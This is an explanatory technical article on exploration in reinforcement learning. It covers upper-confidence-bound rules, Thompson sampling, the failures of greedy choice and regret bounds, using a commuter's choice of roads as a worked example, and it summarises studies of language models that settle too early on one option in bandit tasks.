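# Choosing actions by estimated value plus uncertainty: the argument for optimistic exploration and its drawbacks

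## The rule and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went, and adjusts its later choices. Nobody supplies examples with the right answers attached, so the program has to learn from data it gathers itself. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), this reliance on its own data distinguishes it from other machine learning programs and often limits how well it does. The program may never find a better action if it sticks to what has worked so far, but it gives up reward it could have had if it keeps trying new things.

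One long-standing way to handle this conflict is to score each action by its estimated value plus an allowance for the estimate's uncertainty, then take the action with the highest score. Researchers call this principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

### A commuter with two roads

A commuter who has just moved to a new city drives to work every morning by one of two roads. The ring road runs straight to the office. The river road ends at a junction, where she must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She has no traffic reports, so she can learn how long a road takes only by driving it.

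A *state* is a situation in which the learner has to choose, here being at home or at the junction. An *action* is one of the choices available in a state. The *reward* is the number that follows an action. Here it is minus the number of minutes the stretch of road took, so a quicker drive gives a higher reward. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state, such as "river road, then bridge".

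The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it in a given state and then following a given policy. For state $s$, action $a$ and policy $\pi$,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a\,\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for $a$ itself, the later rewards come from following $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off. A drive that ends at the office needs no shrinking, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Say the commuter's averages so far are 10 minutes for the river road, 18 more over the bridge, and 12 more through the tunnel. The Q-value of the river road is then −28 if she goes on over the bridge and −22 if she goes on through the tunnel. The ring road takes 25 minutes. Which road looks better from home therefore depends on what she does at the junction.

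Suppose roadworks close the tunnel for a while. The *greedy action*, the one with the highest estimated Q-value regardless of uncertainty, is then the ring road. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a few unlucky early trials can make the best action look worse than another, and that a learner that is always greedy then never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

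The simplest fix is to explore at random. Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the learner takes the greedy action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an action at random. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and two roads, the commuter takes the ring road on 95 per cent of mornings and the river on 5 per cent, since half of her random picks are the ring road too. Kaelbling and colleagues object that such a learner is as likely to experiment with a hopeless action as with a promising one. It also keeps experimenting at the same rate unless someone lowers $\epsilon$ over time.

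*Regret* is the reward lost over a whole run compared with always taking the best action. If the bridge route's true average is 23 minutes and the ring road's is 25, forty mornings on the ring road add up to 80 minutes of regret. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer regret to a guarantee only that the learner will eventually find the best action, because regret includes mistakes whenever they happen.

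Travel times on the same road vary from morning to morning because of traffic lights and rain. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 minutes on either road. More trips won't reduce this noise, but they will reduce uncertainty about the average time, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*. The standard error of an average over $n$ trips is $8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 4 minutes after four trips, 2 after sixteen, and 1 after sixty-four. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long technical overview, describes what goes wrong when a designer confuses noise with epistemic uncertainty. A program rewarded for encountering outcomes it failed to predict will keep returning to outcomes that nobody could predict, a failure known as the noisy TV problem.

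### Estimated value plus uncertainty

The *optimistic rule* is

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,\left[\,Q(s,a) + \beta \times U(s,a)\,\right].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's current estimate of the Q-value. The *uncertainty term*, or bonus, $U(s,a)$ is large when the estimate rests on little data and shrinks as data come in. The constant $\beta$ weights the bonus, and "arg max" means the action for which the bracket is largest. If $\beta U$ is large enough that the true value has only a small probability of exceeding $Q + \beta U$, the sum is an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB.

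In simple problems, the standard error can serve as $U$. Adding a factor that grows slowly with the total number of trials leads to UCB1, the best-known version of the rule. In problems too large for counting, the disagreement among several separately trained estimators can serve as $U$ instead.

Suppose the commuter has driven the ring road sixteen times and the river road, with the bridge, four times. With the standard error as $U$ and $\beta$ set to 2, the sums are these:

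| Road | Trips | Estimated value | $U$ | Score with $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 16 | −25 | 2 | −21 |
| River road | 4 | −28 | 4 | −20 |

She takes the river road, although its record so far is worse. Any $\beta$ above 1.5 gives the same choice. At $\beta = 0$ the bonus vanishes and the rule is purely greedy. At a very large $\beta$ the estimated values stop mattering and she always takes the road she knows less well, so she divides her mornings about equally between the two, no matter how much slower one of them is.

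Optimism works because an optimistic choice either turns out well or yields the data that correct the overestimate. If the four river trips were a fair sample, two more trips of 28 minutes bring the river road's score down to about −21.5, below the ring road's −21, and she returns to the ring road, having lost six minutes in all. If the four trips were unlucky and the true average is 23, further trips of about 23 minutes raise the estimate as fast as the bonus falls, so the score stays near −20. After seven of these trips, the river road's average is better than the ring road's even without the bonus. Greedy choice doesn't correct underestimates in this way, because a learner that undervalues an action stops taking it.

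*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gives the general argument. Each estimate has an interval extending $\beta U$ above and below it, and every true value is assumed to lie inside its interval. The best action's true value cannot exceed the top of its interval, which cannot exceed the top of the chosen action's interval because the learner picks the action whose interval has the highest top. So the chosen action falls short of the best by no more than the width of the chosen action's interval. The choice is therefore close to the best available when that interval is narrow, and although it may be poor when the interval is wide, the learner then has good reason to find out more about that action.

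The argument can fail if the true value of the best action lies above its interval, because the learner may then abandon that action for good. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that optimism carries this risk, though a designer can make it as small as desired. The argument also depends on each trial of an action reducing uncertainty about it, which is easy to arrange with two roads and a notebook but much harder when a neural network produces the estimates.

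The conflict has an exact answer, but finding it takes so much computation that a rule of thumb is appealing. The optimistic rule needs only one addition per action. The exact method counts each morning as on time or late, starts from a prior belief about each road, and works backwards from the last morning, computing the best choice for every possible record of successes and failures. Murphy puts the number of such records on the order of $h^{2n}$ for $h$ mornings and $n$ roads. For 250 working days, that is about four billion with two roads and roughly $10^{48}$ with ten. A shortcut, the Gittins index, gives the exact answer for separate options with discounted rewards, but Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no counterpart for problems with delayed rewards.

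The main alternative is *Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling, which dates from 1933. The learner draws one plausible set of values at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that draw. If the commuter's beliefs are bell curves centred on −25 and −28 with standard deviations of 2 and 4, the river road is best in about one draw in four, so she takes it about a quarter of the time. With these beliefs, she would always take it under the optimistic rule with $\beta = 2$. In general, the probability of choosing an action equals the probability, under the learner's beliefs, that it is the best one. As the learner becomes more certain, the draws increasingly favour the same action, and exploration declines without manual adjustment. Murphy reports that the method can achieve optimal regret and that its ease of use has made it common in practice.

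### Whose choices produced the data

The *behaviour policy* collects the data, and the *target policy* is the one whose value the learner wants to know. The data are *on-policy* if the two policies are the same and *off-policy* if they differ. For example, the commuter has on-policy data when she uses her own diary to work out how long her own habit takes. If she borrows a neighbour's diary, or uses her own from a period when she drove differently, the data are off-policy.

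The same trip can change an estimate differently depending on the target. After the tunnel reopens, her estimates for the last stretch are still 12 minutes through the tunnel and 18 over the bridge. One morning she drives the river road in 10 minutes, then takes the bridge as an experiment. SARSA, an on-policy method, adds the estimated value of the action she took next (−18) to the −10 for the river road, so its estimate for the river road moves towards −28. Q-learning, an off-policy method, instead adds the value of the best action at the junction (−12), so its estimate moves towards −22. SARSA therefore includes the effect of her experiments in its estimates, while Q-learning estimates how long the drive would take if she stopped experimenting.

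The difference matters for optimism because a learner that adds a bonus when it chooses actions, but leaves the bonus out of the values it learns, collects data with one policy to evaluate another. Its data are therefore off-policy by design. Off-policy data also have gaps that no calculation can fill. For example, a neighbour who never used the tunnel has no record of how long it takes.

### Where the rule came from

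In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed an early scheme for choosing between two options, which the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes. The player chooses whichever option looks better so far, except at increasingly rare times when the player must try the option sampled less often. In the long run the average reward approaches that of the better option. But these times are set in advance, without regard to the results.

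In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) used the data to decide when to explore. They wrote about slot machines but thought clinical trials, with treatments of unknown worth and a long line of patients, were a worthier application. They first proved that if a rule's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of trials $n$ on every problem, the rule must still try each inferior option at least about $\log n / I$ times in the long run. Here $I$ measures how easily data distinguish that option from the best one. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the two averages, $I = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so options with closer averages take more trials to tell apart. With the commuter's 8 minutes of noise and a gap of 2 minutes, the formula gives $32 \log n$, or about 220 of the first thousand mornings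 on the slower road.

Lai and Robbins then used upper confidence bounds to build a rule that meets the floor, though it differs from the formula above. At each step, the player takes the next option in rotation and compares its upper bound with the estimated average of the current leader. The player tries that option if its bound is at least as high, and otherwise stays with the leader. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987) presented a simpler class of rules based on such bounds. Lai proved them optimal in the long run, and they also did well in simulated runs of moderate length.

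The computer scientist Richard Sutton reached a similar idea in 1990 while working on programs that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, he added an exploration bonus proportional to the square root of the time since the program last tried an action in a given state. He added the bonus to the reward used for learning rather than to the score used to choose an action, so the program could also learn to favor states that lead to neglected actions. In a small maze test, three programs had all learned a long route to the goal when a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and only the program with the bonus found it. The time-based bonus never dies away, which helps when the environment changes but also keeps the program rechecking actions when nothing has changed. This rechecking slightly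 reduced the program's reward before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected the program to eventually fall behind the same program without the bonus in a maze that never changed.

Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation method of 1993 is the closest of these to the modern rule. In *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling describes a program that counts each action's trials and successes, computes a confidence interval for its chance of success, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. If the commuter has arrived on time on 14 of 20 mornings by the ring road and on 1 of 2 by the river, the upper bounds of the 95 per cent intervals are about 0.85 and 0.91, so she tries the river. Kaelbling explains that an upper bound can be high because the action has rarely been tried or because it has usually succeeded, and that one parameter, the width of the intervals, sets the balance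 between gathering information and gathering reward.

### Three objections

The rule can pass over informative actions because its uncertainty term measures only doubt about an action's own value, not what the action would reveal about the others. For example, the commuter might also have a hill road that always takes 45 minutes and overlooks both of the other roads. She knows its time exactly, so its bonus is almost zero and its score is never the highest. Yet one trip over the hill might show her which of the other roads is moving faster.

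The rule can also keep a learner close to what it already does. The learner must estimate the uncertainty term from past data, and in a large problem this includes estimating it for actions unlike any it has taken. If those estimates are too low, or if the designer limits how much new behaviour can differ from old, the commuter explores only small variations on her usual route.

The rule always picks the single action with the highest score. If a navigation service applied it to a thousand drivers using the same records, before any of them had reported back, it would send them all down the same road.

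## Always taking the top-valued action: how a learner settles on a worse one

A greedy learner can miss the best action even when rewards aren't random. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, give an example with one state and two actions. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1, and going right always gives 1. Both estimates start at zero and the learner breaks ties at random, so half the time it goes left first. In those cases, its estimate for left rises above zero and stays there, while its estimate for right remains zero, so it never goes right. Over $T$ rounds it collects $0.9T$ less reward than it would by always going right.

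Rashid and colleagues point out that adding a bonus to the reward for rarely taken actions does not help here. The learner collects the bonus only for the action it takes, so going left raises its estimate for left even further. Going right needs a high score before the learner has ever tried it, so the bonus has to be added to the scores the learner compares when choosing an action, as the optimistic rule does.

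High starting estimates would also work in this example. If both estimates began at 2 and the first trial of an action replaced its starting value, going left once would lower that estimate to 0.1, and the learner would go right next. But neural networks usually start with estimates near zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. High starting estimates don't last in a network, because training on one action also changes the estimates for untried actions. The deep-learning algorithm that Rashid and colleagues build therefore keeps its bonus outside the network.

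### One unlucky trial

Trying each action once is enough to find the best one when rewards are fixed, but not when they vary. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the reward is 0. The learner tries each once, then always takes the option with the higher average reward so far, choosing at random if they are equal.

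| First trial of A | First trial of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays nothing | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | The learner takes A for good |
| Pays | Pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | The learner may settle on either |
| Pays nothing | Pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | The learner takes B for good |
| Pays nothing | Pays nothing | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | The learner picks at random until one pays, then takes that one for good |

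If A fails and B succeeds, A's average is zero. B's average may fall later, but it can't reach zero because it includes a success. So the learner never tries A again, and it loses $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ per round on average. The expected loss over $T$ further rounds is therefore at least

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times T = 0.02\,T.$$

The true figure is higher because the learner can also drop A permanently when both options fail at first. In that case, B is the first to succeed with probability $0.5/(0.6+0.5)$, or 5/11. Including this case raises the chance of dropping A to about 0.29 and the expected loss to about 0.029 per round. Even when both first trials succeed, a few early failures can lower A's average so far that B's average never drops to that level.

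The loss grows in proportion to time because the learner gets no data that could correct the mistake. Only a trial of A can raise A's average, and B's rewards stay about as high as the learner expects. An uncertainty term that grows while an option goes untried, like the one in UCB1, would eventually make the learner try A again.

How much this matters depends on the length of the run. For these two options, the floor that Lai and Robbins proved for rules that do well on every problem comes to about $4.9 \log n$, which is 34 after 1,000 rounds and 68 after a million. The greedy learner's expected loss is at least about 29 after 1,000 rounds, so it may do no worse than a rule that explores. After a million rounds it is at least 29,000. (The floor is a long-run result, and only a rough guide at 1,000 rounds.)

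More trials at the start make the mistake rarer but don't rule it out. If the learner tries each option ten times, A still gives a reward four times or fewer in about one run in six. A's average is then at most 0.4, and B's, which settles near 0.5, may never drop that low. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) generalizes this to people who choose one after another, each seeing the results of earlier choices and taking the option that looks best. When the two options are close enough in value, the chance that everyone takes the worse one is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of starting trials. At that rate, a hundred times as many trials would cut the risk only tenfold.

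A learner whose bonus shrinks too fast can still settle on the worse action. Rashid and colleagues prove this with a noisy version of their example, in which the left action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the right action always gives 0.25. The learner adds $1/(n+1)^2$ to the estimate of an action it has taken $n$ times. If the first try of left gives nothing, left's score drops to 0 + 0.25, while right's score always stays above 0.25. The learner never goes left again, so it has at least a 50% chance of settling on an action worth half as much. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, a learner that got nothing from left would give up on it after 15 tries, and 15 failures in a row happen about once in 33,000 runs.

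*Bandit Social Learning* shows that the bonus must also grow with the length of the run. If $\eta$ is the limit on how optimistic or pessimistic the choosers can be, the chance of total failure is at least about $e^{-c\eta}$ for some constant $c$. With a fixed amount of optimism, the chance of failure therefore stays above a fixed level, however long the run.

### When greedy choice does well

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) lists several drawbacks of exploration. It burdens the person the system experiments on, while later users get most of the benefit. It also makes a large system harder to build. And a shopping site can't force its customers to try unpopular products to get reviews. These drawbacks make it useful to know when a learner can do without exploration.

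Their answer turns on what the learner knows in advance about how the options relate. Suppose it knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.1. Then a long run on B, averaging 0.5, reveals that A pays 0.6, and the greedy learner switches. Without that knowledge, A might just as well pay 0.3. B would then be the better option, and it would pay 0.5 in either case, so no number of rounds on B could tell the two possibilities apart. Slivkins and colleagues call the false possibility a *decoy*. In symbols, if $f^*$ gives the true average reward of each option and $a^*$ is the best option, a decoy is another possible reward function $f$ whose own best option $b$ satisfies

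$$f(b) = f^*(b) < f^*(a^*).$$

The theorem covers problems with a finite list of possible reward functions and bell-shaped noise. In each round, the learner finds the function that best fits its data and takes the best option under that function. If the true function has no decoy, expected regret grows at most in proportion to $\log t$, whatever data the learner starts with. If the true function has a decoy and the learner starts with a single trial of each option, the learner has a positive probability of taking the decoy's option forever, so expected regret grows in proportion to $t$.

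The problems where greedy choice succeeds are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because Slivkins and colleagues show that without decoys, any algorithm succeeds if it stops taking options that its data have shown to be inferior. They also find decoys for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where reward is a linear function of an option's features or varies smoothly from one option to the next. When there is a decoy, though, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of failure is positive, and it may be tiny. Their general lower bound has the form $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference between the decoy and any other possible function wherever the two disagree. For two options and a difference of 0.1, the exponent is of the order of −200. The theorem therefore settles whether regret eventually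 grows in proportion to time, but for a short run the size of the constant may matter more.

Greedy choice also does well when there are very many options and a good share of them are nearly the best. A learner that drops one good option after an unlucky trial loses little, because others remain. If 1,000 options have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 50 of them succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, and it is almost impossible for all 50 to start badly. Slivkins and colleagues credit this result to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) and to Jedor and Louëdec's *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). One example Slivkins and colleagues give has far more than $\sqrt{T}$ options for $T$ rounds, with average rewards drawn uniformly at random. Jedor and Louëdec prove near-optimal worst-case bounds for a greedy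 learner that first narrows a large set of options to a sample. They argue that for many problems of moderate length greedy choice is the best compromise between guarantees, performance and the amount of computation.

Variety in the cases can also make a greedy learner try different actions. Suppose a clinic chooses between two drugs after seeing each patient's age and blood pressure. Which drug looks better may change from patient to patient, so both keep producing data even though the clinic never experiments. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that greedy choice is optimal in the long run for two options, provided that rewards are linear in the patient's features and the patients are varied enough. With more options or less variety, the proof guarantees this only with some probability. The same paper proposes Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts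 greedy, tests whether its choices are producing enough variety in the data, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they aren't.

Linearity matters here because it lets the clinic apply what it learns from one patient to very different ones. Slivkins and colleagues show that if reward only varies smoothly with the patient's features, decoys are common again, even when patients vary widely.

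### Language models that commit early

Researchers have also tested whether language models explore when they make decisions. In a typical test, the prompt describes the options and lists the model's past choices and the resulting rewards. The model picks an option, the researchers add the result to the list, and they ask again. The model's weights stay fixed and no formula adds a bonus for uncertainty, so any exploration has to come from how the model responds to the list.

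Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, had three models choose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Rewards over 100 rounds were too noisy to separate good methods from bad ones, so the researchers counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. The table compares GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, with three standard algorithms on the share of such runs and the share of greedy choices.

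| Who chooses | Runs that never use the best button in the second half | Choices of the button with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, given each button's average | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, given averages, a hint to explore and room to reason | 0% | 69% |

Each GPT-4 row is based on only ten runs, though the basic prompt also failed in more than 60 per cent of 20 longer runs. With that prompt, GPT-4 wasn't strictly greedy, since it pressed the button with the best average only about half the time, but it still got stuck as often as a greedy learner. Giving it the averages made it almost perfectly greedy, which didn't help. The only prompt that worked combined the averages with a hint and step-by-step reasoning. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, this prompt failed 3 per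 cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when GPT-4 worked from the raw list, so part of its difficulty was keeping track of the record.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how many options a model never tries. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 rounds on each of 64 problems. With 10 options and written reasoning, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) left 60 per cent untried and the two larger ones 35 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three left about 75 per cent untried. With 20 options, even the larger models left 55 per cent untried. Fifty rounds is short for 20 options, and the larger models had lower regret than UCB on those problems. But with both 10 and 20 options, the models had mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten rounds.

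The cause differed with model size. When one option filled the list of past choices, the smallest model picked it 96 per cent of the time however low its reward, so it was copying. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, copied only 14 per cent of the time and mostly chose greedily. When asked to calculate the UCB scores and act on them, it identified the right option in 87 per cent of cases. But even when its calculation was right, it chose the option with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time, and took the best of the options it had already tried 58 per cent of the time.

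Schmied and colleagues found several ways to reduce the problem. Making the model try every option once at the start helped most, and brought the largest model close to UCB. Training the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning raised the share of options it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new option during that training raised the share from 50 to 70 per cent. Unlike the bonus in the two-action example, this one was added to the reward. It still worked because training covered many problems and could teach a general habit of trying new options.

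Raising a language model's *temperature*, which makes its word choice more random, is a less reliable fix. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 rounds at several temperatures. At temperatures of 1 or below, 85 to 90 per cent of runs never used the best option in their second half, against 46.5 per cent for greedy choice. At 1.5 these failures disappeared and regret fell below that of greedy choice, but the model produced more invalid answers and kept choosing inferior options. Temperature is unreliable because it changes individual words, and a differently worded answer may still name the same action. Gurjar and colleagues instead had the model list several candidate actions and drew among them, at first almost evenly and later in favour of those with the highest probability under the model. This also removed the failures, with regret of 28.7, compared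 with 34.6 at temperature 1.5 and 17.6 for UCB.

Early commitment doesn't always reduce reward. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two options for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per setting. When both options gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, the models put at least 80 of their 100 choices on one option in 90 to 97 per cent of runs at temperature zero. This shows a habit rather than a mistake, since the options were equally good. When one option gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25, the models chose the better one at least 95 per cent of the time. But the better option was also listed first, and the models nearly always tried the first-listed option first, which made the test easier. They also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. *Semantic Bandits*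 (2026) finds that option labels with no connection to the rewards also bias how models explore.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the worked example. A model handed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Over 50 rounds and 30 runs, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds, and often on the worse one. UCB mostly settled on the better helper. In a further test, four different models answered science questions and chose whom to consult. GPT-5 was told to balance exploring with exploiting, yet it consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 cases. Choi and colleagues then had an optimistic rule choose the partners instead, with an uncertainty term based on features such as how much a partner's answer differed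 from the model's own. This spread the consultations more widely and lowered regret. On another task, the models' own choices had been worse than random ones.

Models also commit early when they search for a single good answer. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built a tree in which some branches give high rewards at first and then level off, while others start low and end high. With 48 queries, GPT-5 found rewards averaging 63 per cent of the maximum, against 96 per cent for a short program that picked branches at random, favouring promising ones. Splitting the 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's average to 94 per cent. A single run could have made all the same queries, so the gain must come from breaking the early commitment. The split made little difference to GPT-5 on the other two tasks, finding a narrow peak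 and satisfying hidden logical conditions.

These failure rates come from GPT-5 and older models, and JafariRaviz and colleagues ran the full GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so newer models may do better. One sign of this comes from *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts laboratory tests for rodents. Claude Opus 4.7 solved a maze with several arms in every trial, while the best open-weight model solved it in 10 per cent. But that maze mainly tests whether a model remembers where it has been, and a model that remembers every past choice can still never return to an option that failed on its first trial.

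## Independent options: how the uncertainty term prevents the mistake

A greedy learner can drop the best option after one failure because nothing later raises that option's score. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule, UCB1, whose scores do rise with neglect. The learner tries every option once, then always takes the option with the highest value of

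$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the option's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of trials across all options. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose option A fails on its first trial and option B succeeds. The learner returns to A by the seventh trial at the latest, even if B never fails.

The rule is best suited to independent options, because each option's estimate depends only on its own trials. Optimism can fail when the learner uses a flexible model to generalize from one case to another, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

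### Where the square root and the logarithm come from

Both come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ trials exceeds the true mean by $a$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2na^2}$, and the same limit holds for falling short by $a$. Setting this probability equal to $p$ and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2n}}.$$

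The square root of $n$ also appears in the commuter's standard error. The formula has a logarithm because large errors are so rare that a slightly larger bonus makes $p$ much smaller. Auer and colleagues set $p = t^{-4}$, which turns the formula into the UCB1 bonus. The probability has to fall over time because the learner makes a new comparison every round, and with a fixed chance of error per round, the number of mistakes would grow in proportion to the length of the run.

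Suppose the learner has tried A 100 times, with an average of 0.6, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Then $t = 110$ and $2 \ln t$ is about 9.4. A scores $0.6 + \sqrt{9.4/100}$, or about 0.91, and B scores $0.5 + \sqrt{9.4/10}$, or about 1.47, so the learner takes B.

If B's average stays at 0.5, the learner takes B 48 times in a row. By then B has had 58 trials, and both scores are about 0.918, with A's slightly higher. If the true means are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, those 48 trials yield 4.8 fewer successes on average than taking A would have. If B's true mean is 0.7, they let the learner discover that B is better.

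After that, both options continue to be chosen, with A getting a growing share of the trials. If the averages stayed exactly at 0.6 and 0.5, B would get about 250 of the first 1,000 trials, 880 of the first 10,000 and 2,500 of the first million.

### Why a worse option gets few trials

Take an option whose true mean $\mu$ is lower than the best option's mean $\mu^*$ by a gap $\Delta$. Auer and colleagues show that the learner can choose it in a given round only if at least one of these holds:

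1. The best option's estimate is too low, by at least its bonus.
2. The worse option's estimate is too high, by at least its bonus.
3. The worse option has had too few trials, so that twice its bonus is still more than $\Delta$.

To see why, write $c$ for the worse option's bonus and $c^*$ for the best option's. If all three are false, then

$$\bar{x} + c \;<\; \mu + 2c \;\le\; \mu^* \;<\; \bar{x}^* + c^*,$$

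so the best option has the higher score and the learner takes it.

The third condition stops holding after enough trials. In a run of $T$ rounds, the bonus is at most $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, so twice the bonus is at most $\Delta$ once $n$ reaches $8\ln T/\Delta^2$.

The first two conditions each have probability at most $t^{-4}$ for given numbers of trials. Those numbers depend on luck, so the proof allows for every possible pair of them, of which there are at most $t^2$. That leaves a probability of at most $2t^{-2}$ in round $t$. Added up over all rounds, this comes to no more than $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, however long the run. The expected number of trials of the worse option is therefore at most

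$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each of these trials adds $\Delta$ to the regret on average, so the option contributes at most $8\ln T/\Delta$ plus a small constant. The total regret over the worse options therefore grows with the logarithm of time, while the greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to time. This result holds after any number of rounds and for any rewards between 0 and 1, provided that each option's expected reward stays the same and each result arrives before the next choice.

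The limit on expected regret rises as the gap shrinks, but each mistake loses only $\Delta$, so the loss over $T$ rounds can never exceed $T\Delta$. With two options, the two limits are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{8\ln T/T}$, so the expected regret is never much more than $\sqrt{8T\ln T}$, whatever the gap. For a million rounds, that is about 10,500.

The argument does not depend much on the details of UCB1. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces it to the condition that, with high probability, every option's estimate differs from its true mean by no more than its bonus throughout the run. Once a worse option's bonus falls below a quarter of its gap, the learner can't choose it again unless some estimate breaks that condition. The same proof covers bonuses based on each option's measured variance. It also covers rewards with occasional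 extreme values if the learner uses an average that is less sensitive to them. It doesn't cover problems where the gap changes from case to case, as it would between patients.

### The least exploration any rule can do

The Lai–Robbins floor for a worse option is about $\ln T/I$ trials. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means 0.5 and 0.6, the measure $I$ of how easily data distinguish the two options is

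$$I = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) gives a proof that shows where the floor comes from. Suppose a rule tried B only half as often as the floor requires, and consider a second problem that is identical except that B succeeds slightly more often than A. There is a chance of roughly $e^{-Im}$ that B's first $m$ trials in the second problem would still look like those of an option with a mean of 0.5. With $m$ at half the floor, this chance is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. When this happens, the rule would neglect the better option for nearly all of the $T$ rounds, so its expected number of mistakes on the second problem would be at least about $\sqrt{T}$, which is far more than logarithmic.

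The table compares the floor with UCB1 and greedy choice after a million rounds, for means of 0.6 and 0.5.

| | Trials of the worse option | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins floor | 680 | 68 |
| UCB1, if the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.5 | 2,500 | 250 |
| UCB1, limit from the proof | 11,100 | 1,110 |
| Greedy choice after one trial of each | at least 290,000 | at least 29,000 |

The proven limit is about 16 times the floor. Roughly a factor of four comes from looseness in the proof, and the other factor of four is real extra exploration. The limit is also useless for short runs, because with this gap it exceeds the number of rounds until about round 7,100. After 1,000 rounds, UCB1 would have lost about 25 and greedy choice at least 29.

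Random exploration can also achieve logarithmic regret if it declines at the right rate. Auer and colleagues prove this for an epsilon-greedy rule whose $\epsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the designer must know a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best options. They also compared several rules on seven problems, with 100 runs of 100,000 trials each. The epsilon-greedy rule was almost always the best when tuned to each problem, but its results worsened quickly when the tuning was off. It also did less well with many inferior options of differing quality, because it explores them all equally. An optimistic rule with a smaller bonus than UCB1's usually came close to the tuned epsilon-greedy rule without any tuning for the problem. Optimism doesn't always earn more reward, so the strongest practical argument for it is that it needs less advance knowledge.

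### Choosing the size of the bonus

That smaller bonus came from UCB1-tuned, a variant that accounts for how much each option's rewards vary. Its bonus is at most about 35 per cent of UCB1's. UCB1-tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all the tests, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a limit on its regret.

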